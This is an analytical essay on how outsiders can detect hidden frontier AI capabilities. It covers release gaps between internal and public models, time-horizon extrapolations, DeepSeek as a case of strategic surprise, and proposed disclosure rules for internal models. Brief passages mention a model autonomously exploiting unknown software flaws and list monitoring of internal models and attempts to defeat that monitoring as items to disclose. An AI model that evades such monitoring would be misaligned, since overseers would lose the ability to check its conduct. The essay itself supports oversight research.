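By late 2026 there was evidence that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Between October 2025 and October 2026 this index rose about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, and METR judged that AI doing research work was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found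 most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence, summarises the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Cotra then estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. She puts the figure at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

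Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain in methods then requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's employees say informally that internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

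The agreement between the figures of ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks. If compute for experiments mattered twice as much as labour, Cotra's reasoning would give a range of eight to twenty-seven before any adjustment. The employees' estimates have risen steeply, but this kind of evidence proved unreliable in the first weeks of Mythos Preview. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite an average of four times for Mythos Preview in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

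According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup in AI capabilities as of August 2026. Anthropic's own tests already suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend. Both could be right, because Anthropic's index follows one company, while Epoch AI compares many and can test only the models it has access to. But an analyst who relied on Epoch AI's public index would have concluded that progress had not sped up.

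### The release gap on record

Companies seldom publish the date on which their staff first used a model, so outsiders can rarely calculate its release gap.

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. He said OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. His colleague Noam Brown wrote that people at frontier laboratories usually know the state of the art months before anyone else, though this result had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. Less than three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, a different model, so someone who tested it thoroughly in August would have underrated what the company could already do in mathematics.

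In September 2025, OpenAI entered the publicly available GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model in the ICPC, the leading university programming contest. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and the experimental model solved the hardest, for a combined total one higher than the best human team's, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The difference between the models was small, but the contest had no harder problems that could have shown a larger one.

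Anthropic published the date its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026. Early signs in training had suggested that the model was very capable, so the company ran a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely. Testers found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after staff began using it, and gave access only to a small group of partners, for defending against cyberattacks. This was the first time the company had published a system card for a model without putting the model on general sale.

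The public got comparable abilities in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (Engadget, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*). Its staff had begun using Mythos Preview more than three months earlier. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which at first only vetted partners could use.

Anthropic explained in the system card for the pair that Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model through distillation, or building frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, such a request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anyone who asked Fable 5 for help with designing a large training run could therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 instead. Although Fable 5 was public, outsiders did not have access to some of its most important abilities.

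Governments can also delay or reverse a release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In these cases American officials knew about the models, while private analysts and foreign governments could not test them.

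Outside testing before a release sometimes gives a minimum for how long a company had a model before releasing it. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release in September, so the model must have existed at least two weeks earlier. The testing period does not show how long Anthropic's staff had been using it.

| Model | Earliest date or evidence of the model | Access for outsiders | Gap |
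|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Announcement on 19 July 2025 | No release planned for several months | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use from 24 February 2026 | Selected partners from 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks to partners |
| Claude Fable 5 | "Extensive internal use" before release | General release in June 2026, with safeguards | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days of outside testing | General release in September 2026 | At least 2 weeks |

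### Whether the gap is growing

These cases are too few to show a trend. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. That is longer than the six weeks before partners received Mythos Preview, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted time spent on preparation, while Anthropic gave the date staff began using an early version.

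The record is also biased toward short gaps, because outsiders can calculate a release gap only after the company has released the model. The longest gaps therefore stay out of the record the longest. If a company had kept a model to itself for two years and still not released it, that gap would not appear in the record.

Commercial pressure tends to shorten the time a model stays inside the company before release. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, who argued in June 2026 that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profits shrink. Each week of delay cuts into that period. Anthropic's release dates fit this account. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September, less than three months after Fable 5. These dates also imply that Anthropic was already developing Fable 5.1 while outsiders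 were still getting to know Fable 5.

Safety concerns and government requests both delayed releases in 2026, and the value of AI for research gives companies another reason to wait. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, and four expected a public release. One participant described a middle course in which a company would train a large model, keep it private so that rivals could not copy it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

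If companies released models often but never sold their best one, the published record would still show frequent releases and short gaps. Insiders' advantage could also grow without a secret model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can do much more with more compute for each task, so a company may get better results from a public model than its customers can afford.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between companies' internal models and public ones makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand and react to it. Earlier release would give private analysts more to observe, but it would also give attackers the same model at the same time. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for that reason.

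### What a four-month gap could hide

METR's best-known measure of capability, the time horizon, can convert a delay in months into a difference in ability. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To measure task length, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours without already knowing the project.

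Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers testers can check. If the trend continues, and if a company's newest internal model is already where public models will be when it comes out, then:

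Internal horizon = public horizon × 2 ^ (release gap ÷ doubling time)

If the release gap is four months, the internal model's horizon is 27 × 2^(4 ÷ 3.6), or about 58 hours. That is just over seven eight-hour working days, compared with a little over three for the public model. The table compares METR's latest doubling time with the longer one of about seven months that IFP cited earlier in 2026.

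| Release gap | Internal horizon if horizons double every 7 months | Internal horizon if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 33 hours | 40 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 58 hours |
| 6 months | 49 hours | 86 hours |

With a four-month gap, the internal model's horizon is about one and a half times as long as the public model's at the slower rate, and more than twice as long at the faster rate. So when progress speeds up, outsiders fall further behind in what they know about capability, even if the release delay stays the same.

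The 58-hour estimate is much less certain than its ratio to the public figure of 27 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for differences among the people who did the tasks. A systematic error as large as those differences would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so 58 hours could be anywhere from 25 to 133. The public figure would shift by the same factor, so the ratio would stay the same. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

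The statistician William Fithian found a different weakness in the measure when he reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This makes past doublings hard to compare. It matters less for a step from 27 to 58 hours, provided difficulty keeps rising as steadily for tasks that long.

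A more serious objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from test scores with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and its staff found none of the new evaluations designed by AI useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the 58-hour model would not do a week of a researcher's job unaided. It would still be better than the public model at work that a computer can check, such as coding, mathematics and searching for security flaws, where surprises are most likely to come first.

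### How hidden capability comes to light

Some companies show what an unreleased model can do by publishing its results. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The theorem implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup's system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Proofs are unusually good evidence because outsiders can check them without trusting the company. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*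 (2026) that the proof-checking program Lean had certified this proof and that human experts had understood it.

The proof revealed the model's ability before its release, but it did not show how many other problems the system had failed to solve, or how much of the achievement was due to the model rather than the startup's software.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three support the security of some of these methods and one describes a new attack, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack is a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*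 (2026) that the attack does not break the two lattice standards the US government has adopted, though the panel expects the attack to improve.

The panel dated its assessment November, so its members either finished it within a day of the papers' release or saw the papers before the public did. Anthropic decided when everyone else would learn of the attack. Outsiders could not tell from the papers how long the company had known about it or what else the model had found.

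Employees sometimes speak publicly before their companies do. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP took the letter to mean that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. The letter came about four months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and was one of the earlier public signs that something had changed. But IFP noted that it contained no specific evidence, and readers could not tell from it which company was furthest ahead or by how much. With so many signatures, the worry is unlikely to be one person's misreading, but people who work on AI may share the same mistaken enthusiasm.

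A share sale can force a company to be more specific. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, according to Cotra. The company defines this threshold as progress at twice its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. In June it had reported seeing no sustained doubling caused by AI, so the filing let outsiders date a change in the company's judgement. The filing came within days of METR's report, however, and Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

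Leaks can come before official announcements, but they usually reveal less. In late March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in a data store that anyone could search. The company confirmed that it was testing the model. By then its staff had been using Mythos for about a month, and the official announcement came less than two weeks later. Fortune's readers learned the model's name and that Anthropic described it as a large advance, but they couldn't test that claim.

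Companies also let the public try unreleased models without identifying them. In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Users soon noticed how good it was. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4o and confirmed that it had been testing versions of it on the site. Unlike leaked documents, these tests let outsiders try a model themselves. But a company that tests a model this way is usually about to release it, so outsiders get little warning, and a company that wanted to keep a model secret would not enter it. Many of the models entered are also never released. Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, according to Singh and colleagues in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

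Readers can sometimes recover a little information from a document that a company has censored. METR's report on Anthropic includes a chart of test scores on which some of the models are unnamed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models, and inferred that each was another version of the public model. The scores differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the 29 points a year by which Anthropic's index had been rising. If the inference is right, leaving out those two names concealed very little. But dprkay was guessing at the models' identities, and the chart could not show whether Anthropic had a stronger model that METR had left out.

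Sometimes outsiders learn that a secret discovery exists only from how the people who know about it act. In the same week as Anthropic's lattice papers, US officials urged a faster switch away from some current cryptography because of unpublished discoveries. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these were separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The officials said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

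Outsiders saw the officials urge a faster switch, but they did not see the finding. They could infer from the advice that the government took the danger seriously, but not how the attack worked, how long officials had known about it, or whether AI had played any part. In the 1970s, IBM and the National Security Agency similarly strengthened a cipher in public while keeping the attack against it secret.

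Even so, the advice may have come early enough to be useful. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how an attacker would break the old encryption, as long as it trusts the officials who tell it to hurry. The French and German governments did not have that much trust in American intelligence before Russia invaded Ukraine.

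## Hidden or ignored: what the DeepSeek surprise shows

Scholars of the orthodox school would expect governments to be surprised even if every AI company published its test scores on the day it obtained them, because in the cases these scholars know best, people had the evidence and misread or ignored it. If they are right, the difficulty of seeing AI capabilities is the smaller problem, and more information about the companies would change little. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a test of this view. Its R1 model alarmed investors and officials in January 2025, although the company had been describing its work in public for more than a year.

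### When clear evidence fails to convince

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Over the following days and weeks, American and British weather aircraft fitted with special paper filters collected radioactive material from the test. Such evidence is hard to explain away, yet some senior American officials would not believe that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw further intelligence, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. American estimates had put the first Soviet bomb at least five years later.

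The same thing happened before the Tet Offensive of 1968, when American analysts saw signs of a Communist buildup in South Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the lunar new year holiday. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that military planners make this worse by dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones. Policymakers then feel falsely secure because they expect a clear warning that may never arrive.

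Some scholars drew even bleaker conclusions from the Hamas attack of October 2023. Azar Gat wrote for INSS that every attempt at strategic surprise in the twentieth century had succeeded. His count cannot include attacks that states called off for fear of discovery, so it overstates the attacker's odds. *Bringing Politics Back In*, also about the Hamas attack, concludes that there is no technical or organisational fix for surprise that begins with political leaders' priorities.

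### Brenner's argument against better technology

Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency who now teaches at MIT, applies this pessimism to new technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, published in the journal International Security, Brenner (2026) says he thinks AI could not end strategic surprise by sifting information faster than people can. Most of his reasons would also apply to satellite images or any other new source of information.

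His own summary for Lawfare, *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), begins with the problem of missing data. North Korea is still hard to spy on, secrecy rules keep agencies from sharing what they know, and adversaries plant false evidence, which AI makes cheaper to produce. Data about the past can also mislead. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, since it had never done so before.

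Closed minds are another obstacle. In 1973 the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not dare cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because the idea seemed too improbable. Brenner connects this to a paradox described by the strategist Michael Handel. The riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects and prepares for it, which makes the attack less risky.

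Brenner's last reason is that the future is not fixed. He compares political forecasting with weather forecasting, which has improved greatly but still fails at long range. Politics is harder to forecast because governments, unlike the weather, react to predictions and to one another. He also thinks a government whose AI systems all agreed would be easier to surprise, because nobody would be left to question the shared view.

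Brenner accepts that AI will improve short-term forecasts and that a few more hours or days of warning are valuable. His examples differ on whether better information would have helped. In Cuba, the analysts held their assumption only while they lacked photographs, and they found the missiles within days of the flights resuming in October 1962. In 1973, more photographs would probably not have changed the intelligence chief's mind. Brenner therefore refutes the hope that technology will end surprise, which few reformists hold, but he does not show how far better information can reduce it.

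### What anyone could have known about DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses mathematical models to trade. The table shows what became public about DeepSeek before the alarm, and who had noticed it.

| Date | What became public | Who had noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | DeepSeek's name, its goal of human-level AI, and High-Flyer's stock of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Chinese business press |
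| Late 2023 | Research and models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Programmers who use open models |
| May 2024 | The V2 model, a paper on its methods, and very low prices | Chinese rivals, SemiAnalysis, a co-founder of Anthropic |
| June and July 2024 | A model for writing code and a second long interview with the founder | Bloomberg, the Financial Times |
| Autumn 2024 | A preview of the R1 reasoning model | ChinaTalk, and some Pentagon staff who tried DeepSeek's chatbot |
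| 26 December 2024 | The V3 model, with details of its training and its cost | AI researchers |
| 20 January 2025 | The full R1 model and a paper on its training | Investors and politicians, within a week |

The Chinese journalist Lily Yu interviewed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, when the company was starting out, and reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) that his fund had spent about 1 billion yuan on a computer with 10,000 A100s. She added that no more than five Chinese companies were thought to have over 10,000 such processors. Anyone who read Chinese could therefore have put DeepSeek on a short list of serious developers twenty months before the alarm. Some people who met Liang still dismissed him. Fortune (2025) quotes a business partner who had heard him describe his plan for 10,000 chips: "We didn't take him seriously."

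DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024. Two engineering ideas made it cheap to run. One, mixture of experts, splits much of the model into small sub-networks and uses a few of them for each piece of text, so V2 ran about 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters at a time. The other compresses the model's stored record of the text it has already processed. The compressed record takes up 5 to 13 percent of the usual memory, according to the interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. DeepSeek charged about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices.

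Foreign specialists understood the significance of DeepSeek's V2 within a week of its release. A day after the release, Patel and Nishball (2024) estimated in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* that V2 had needed a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute and was not far behind it. They concluded that Chinese companies were now competitive. A week after the release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed V2 in *Import AI 372* (Clark, 2024). He saw V2 as proof that China had capable teams despite American limits on chip exports, and expected Chinese AI models to matter as Chinese drones and electric cars already did. By the end of the year, ChinaTalk called DeepSeek the Chinese laboratory to watch and reported that the R1 preview had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests.

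SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* identifies V3's reported training cost of $6 million as the main headline behind the frenzy over DeepSeek. That figure covered only the final training run, not the research and experiments before it. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), from DeepSeek, describe training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules.

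According to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), R1 was the first publicly released model to match the way OpenAI's models reasoned. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's American store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, or almost $600 billion. *DeepSeek* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) noted that technology shares partly recovered that week. Nvidia had regained all the value it lost by the end of June.

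Lee points out in *DeepSeek* that many of the improvements in V3 had been public since V2, almost nine months before the fall. Investors did have some new information, since the full R1 was only a week old. But specialists already knew much of what frightened investors, including China's ability to train good models cheaply on limited hardware. The quick recovery also suggests that many investors misread the news when they noticed it.

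In Institutional Investor, the investment consultant Angelo Calvello listed the beliefs that he thought had blinded Americans: that their lead was too large to close, that the company with the most money would stay ahead, and that export controls would hold China back. He counted more than ten technical papers that DeepSeek had put online before the R1 paper. People with these beliefs could have read the papers and still seen no threat.

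### Three explanations of the surprise

Maria Langan Riekhof and Herb Lin use DeepSeek as their main case in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026), a Hoover Institution paper. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* treats the episode as a failure of American intelligence priorities. Jason Ross Arnold cites DeepSeek in AI Frontiers as an example of progress that counting chips does not reveal. The three sources differ about where warning failed.

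| Explanation | Did a trace exist? | Where warning failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langan Riekhof and Lin | Yes, plenty | Officials seldom talked to researchers, and China specialists did not imagine a different technical approach | Regular contact, and exercises that copy a rival's constraints |
| The Cipher Brief | Yes, clear in hindsight | Intelligence agencies did not go beyond early research | More collection and analysis on foreign technology |
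| Arnold | Not in the usual hardware measures | Observers watched chips and data centres, not algorithms | Track algorithms, model designs, data methods, talent and energy too |

Langan Riekhof and Lin define strategic technological surprise in much the usual way, as a surprise that overturns planning assumptions and leads to a major response. The person surprised must be a decision maker responsible for policy, so a fall in share prices would not be enough. They admit that the definition leaves some discretion to policymakers, whose reaction helps determine whether an event counts.

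DeepSeek easily meets part of this definition, because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI. It is harder to find the major response that the definition also requires. Langan Riekhof and Lin compare DeepSeek with Sputnik, the 1957 satellite that shocked Americans because the Soviet Union, which they considered backward, had launched one first. Within months of Sputnik, the United States created a new agency for advanced military research, but it is hard to name an American response to DeepSeek on that scale.

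Langan Riekhof and Lin offer two causes for the surprise, each at a different step of warning. If officials lacked contact with researchers, as they argue, the failure was in communication. Clark's newsletter and SemiAnalysis had both published the right general conclusion by mid-May 2024, which supports this explanation. But Langan Riekhof and Lin cite no documents or interviews about what officials had heard. The Cipher Brief also reports that many leading American AI developers said they were surprised, so officials who called them might have received false reassurance. Specialists who read Chinese papers would have been better sources than the heads of large American companies.

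The other cause was a failure of imagination, which is a problem of interpretation. Observers assumed that better AI always needs better hardware. DeepSeek's engineers could not buy the best chips, so they adapted their software to weaker ones. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend asking scientists to solve a rival's problem under the rival's constraints. That exercise might well have worked here, because engineers told to train a large model on chips with slow links would have looked for ways to send less data between them.

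Export controls also illustrate Brenner's point that governments change the future they are trying to predict. A policy meant to slow Chinese developers also gave them more reason to find efficient methods. The controls still hurt them. In his July 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money, and estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result.

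The Cipher Brief draws a stronger conclusion than its clues support. The clues include a 1,950-square-metre office and the generous computing subsidies in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city. Both would also have fitted many startups that never became important, so in Wohlstetter's terms they were closer to noise than to signals. The 10,000 chips were a much better signal, because only a handful of Chinese companies had that many.

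The Cipher Brief also reports that some Pentagon staff were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024. So some people in the government knew about the company, but it seems no one told senior officials why it mattered. Agencies may have sent a secret warning that officials ignored, but the public record doesn't show whether this happened.

Collection had not failed, so asking the CIA and the National Security Agency to collect more on foreign technology would not fix the steps of warning that did. The Cipher Brief's less prominent proposals address those steps. It recommends annual assessments of important technologies and easier contact between intelligence officers and American companies. Agencies now treat such contact as a form of foreign intelligence collection, so an officer needs approval before consulting an American engineer. This rule is a plausible reason for the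 silence that Langan Riekhof and Lin describe. It is also the kind of ordinary procedure that Zegart blamed for the missed hijackers in 2001, and a reform could change it.

Arnold is right that someone who ranked developers by compute would have placed DeepSeek too low. But DeepSeek's 10,000 A100s also helped outsiders find the company, and they disagreed about how much more hardware it had. ChinaTalk reported a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes both the H100 and its weaker versions. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the deterrence plan that Arnold criticises, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters noted that Wang gave no evidence. Five times the admitted number of chips would make DeepSeek's success less mysterious, so the surprise was partly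 about uncounted hardware.

DeepSeek described the algorithms in its papers, so Arnold's broader list of things to track would have caught its advance. He acknowledges that the openness of Chinese models helps American observers. In this case, the failure came later than his explanation suggests, after the information was already public. His explanation better fits a company that makes the same advance and tells nobody.

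Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore explain the DeepSeek surprise best, with some help from The Cipher Brief's remarks on procedure. Outsiders detected the company and a few interpreted it correctly, but their conclusions either did not reach policymakers or did not persuade them. Ikani recommends judging warnings by their degree of success instead of calling them successes or failures. By that standard, private analysts did well on DeepSeek and governments did poorly.

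### An unusually easy case for open sources

DeepSeek chose to share its work, so its case cannot show how often AI leaves a trace. Anyone could download its models and test them. Wang and Kantarcioglu, who worked outside the company, explained the main methods behind V3 and R1 in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), within two months of R1's release. Liang Wenfeng had said in 2023 that he planned to share most of DeepSeek's results. A year later he said that the company lost nothing by publishing, and that it gained respect and attracted talented people.

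When a trace is certain to exist, outsiders can fail only in interpreting it or acting on it. DeepSeek therefore gives a rough idea of how much surprise would remain if AI companies hid nothing, and it suggests the amount would be considerable. The orthodox school can fairly claim that much, but a case in which everything was public cannot show that secrecy matters less than inattention.

Langan Riekhof and Lin write that papers, patents and international business provide ample early warning of new technologies, which are now less likely to surprise anyone because innovation is so open. That was true of DeepSeek, the case they studied, but it is much less true of American developers, which no longer publish their most important methods.

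### A 2026 surprise with little public warning

Outsiders had much less warning of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at hacking. Anyone watching DeepSeek had almost nine months between V2 and the market's fall, whereas the leak about Mythos Preview came less than two weeks before the official announcement. Before the leak, outsiders could not have learned from chip counts, papers or public models that the system existed or what it could do.

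Outsiders had some warning. Britain's AI Security Institute had been measuring steady gains in the hacking ability of public models, so analysts could expect a model like this eventually, but they could not tell whether it would come in April 2026 or a year later. Langan Riekhof and Lin have a category for surprises of timing, in which people expect a technology but not so soon. They include the Soviet bomb of 1949 in it.

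The other two steps of warning caused less trouble. Anthropic had already tested the model and shared it with partners who could repair their systems. In June the US government used export controls against the company, a larger response than DeepSeek provoked. DeepSeek and the models that followed it deserve part of the credit, because by 2026 few officials still needed persuading that AI could matter to national security. American officials may also have known about Mythos Preview before the public did.

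Officials overlooked public evidence about DeepSeek, whereas with Mythos Preview they were ready to act but outsiders had almost no evidence until Anthropic provided it. Two cases cannot show which kind of surprise is more common. Mythos Preview also became publicly known only because Anthropic chose to announce it. A developer that wanted to keep such a model for itself, or a government that wanted to use it against someone else's computers, would have had no reason to announce it.

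The Modern War Institute expects the first superintelligence to be harder to detect than the Soviet bomb, because there will probably be nothing like the paper filters that caught radioactive dust in 1949. A company's tests of a new model release no such dust, so the nearest substitute would be someone inside the company who has seen the results and may disclose them.

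## Getting information from inside: disclosure rules, outside testers and whistleblowers

The staff of an AI company know most of what outsiders cannot see, including its test scores, its new methods and how long it has had its best model. Supporters of disclosure rules think the reformist remedy can still work if it relies less on watching companies and more on learning what their staff know. A law can require developers to report on internal models, a company can let outside testers in, and an employee can go to the authorities. All three already happen to some degree, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

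### What access has revealed

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and kept a fuller version private. The public version acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the early warning threshold Anthropic set for itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two.

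METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its own estimate, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for faster progress.

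An earlier review of a different part of the same report drew on less information. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version, without the fuller access that Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. They called their review relatively lightweight.

Reviewers can sometimes improve the public record too. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, because it expected the company to revise the public text and wanted the second to cover the changes.

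Even with access, the evidence was ambiguous, as Betts would have expected. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted from its later assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain about it. METR's conclusion about the July models also came late, reaching the public on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned.

### What developers could disclose

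Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions that developers should answer about their internal models, and presented it at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a large machine learning conference. They count a model as internal if its developer uses it for privileged work such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the systems that train other models, even if customers can use it too. The more common definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use, so it would leave a company with nothing to report about a public model that it ran internally with far more compute than any customer could afford.

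| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on two public tests of research and software work, the share of internal computing they use, and any large jump over public models in fields such as hacking | How far the company is ahead of what it sells, and whether it is moving effort into automated research |
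| Usage | The tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | How much of the research the models already do, and how far an accident could spread |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and scores on tests for misbehaviour | Whether the precautions suit the risk |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company reviews its rules | Who controls the strongest systems, and whether staff can raise concerns |

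An outsider who knew the share of computing could better predict what the internal models can do, and a rising share would suggest that the company was automating more of its research.

Charnock and colleagues pick four items as most urgent: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards exist, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They were thinking mainly of safety, and someone worried about strategic surprise would choose differently, since only the second item directly concerns hidden capability. They also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use and what length of task it handled, but dropped both questions as less important. These questions come close to measuring the release gap and the time horizon, the two numbers an outsider most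 needs to estimate how far a company is ahead of its public models.

The group wants a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in 90 days, so the requirement to report significant changes sooner matters more than the 90-day schedule. It is also harder to enforce, because the company decides what counts as significant. The group prefers a separate periodic report to a section in each system card, because a company publishes a system card only when it announces a model.

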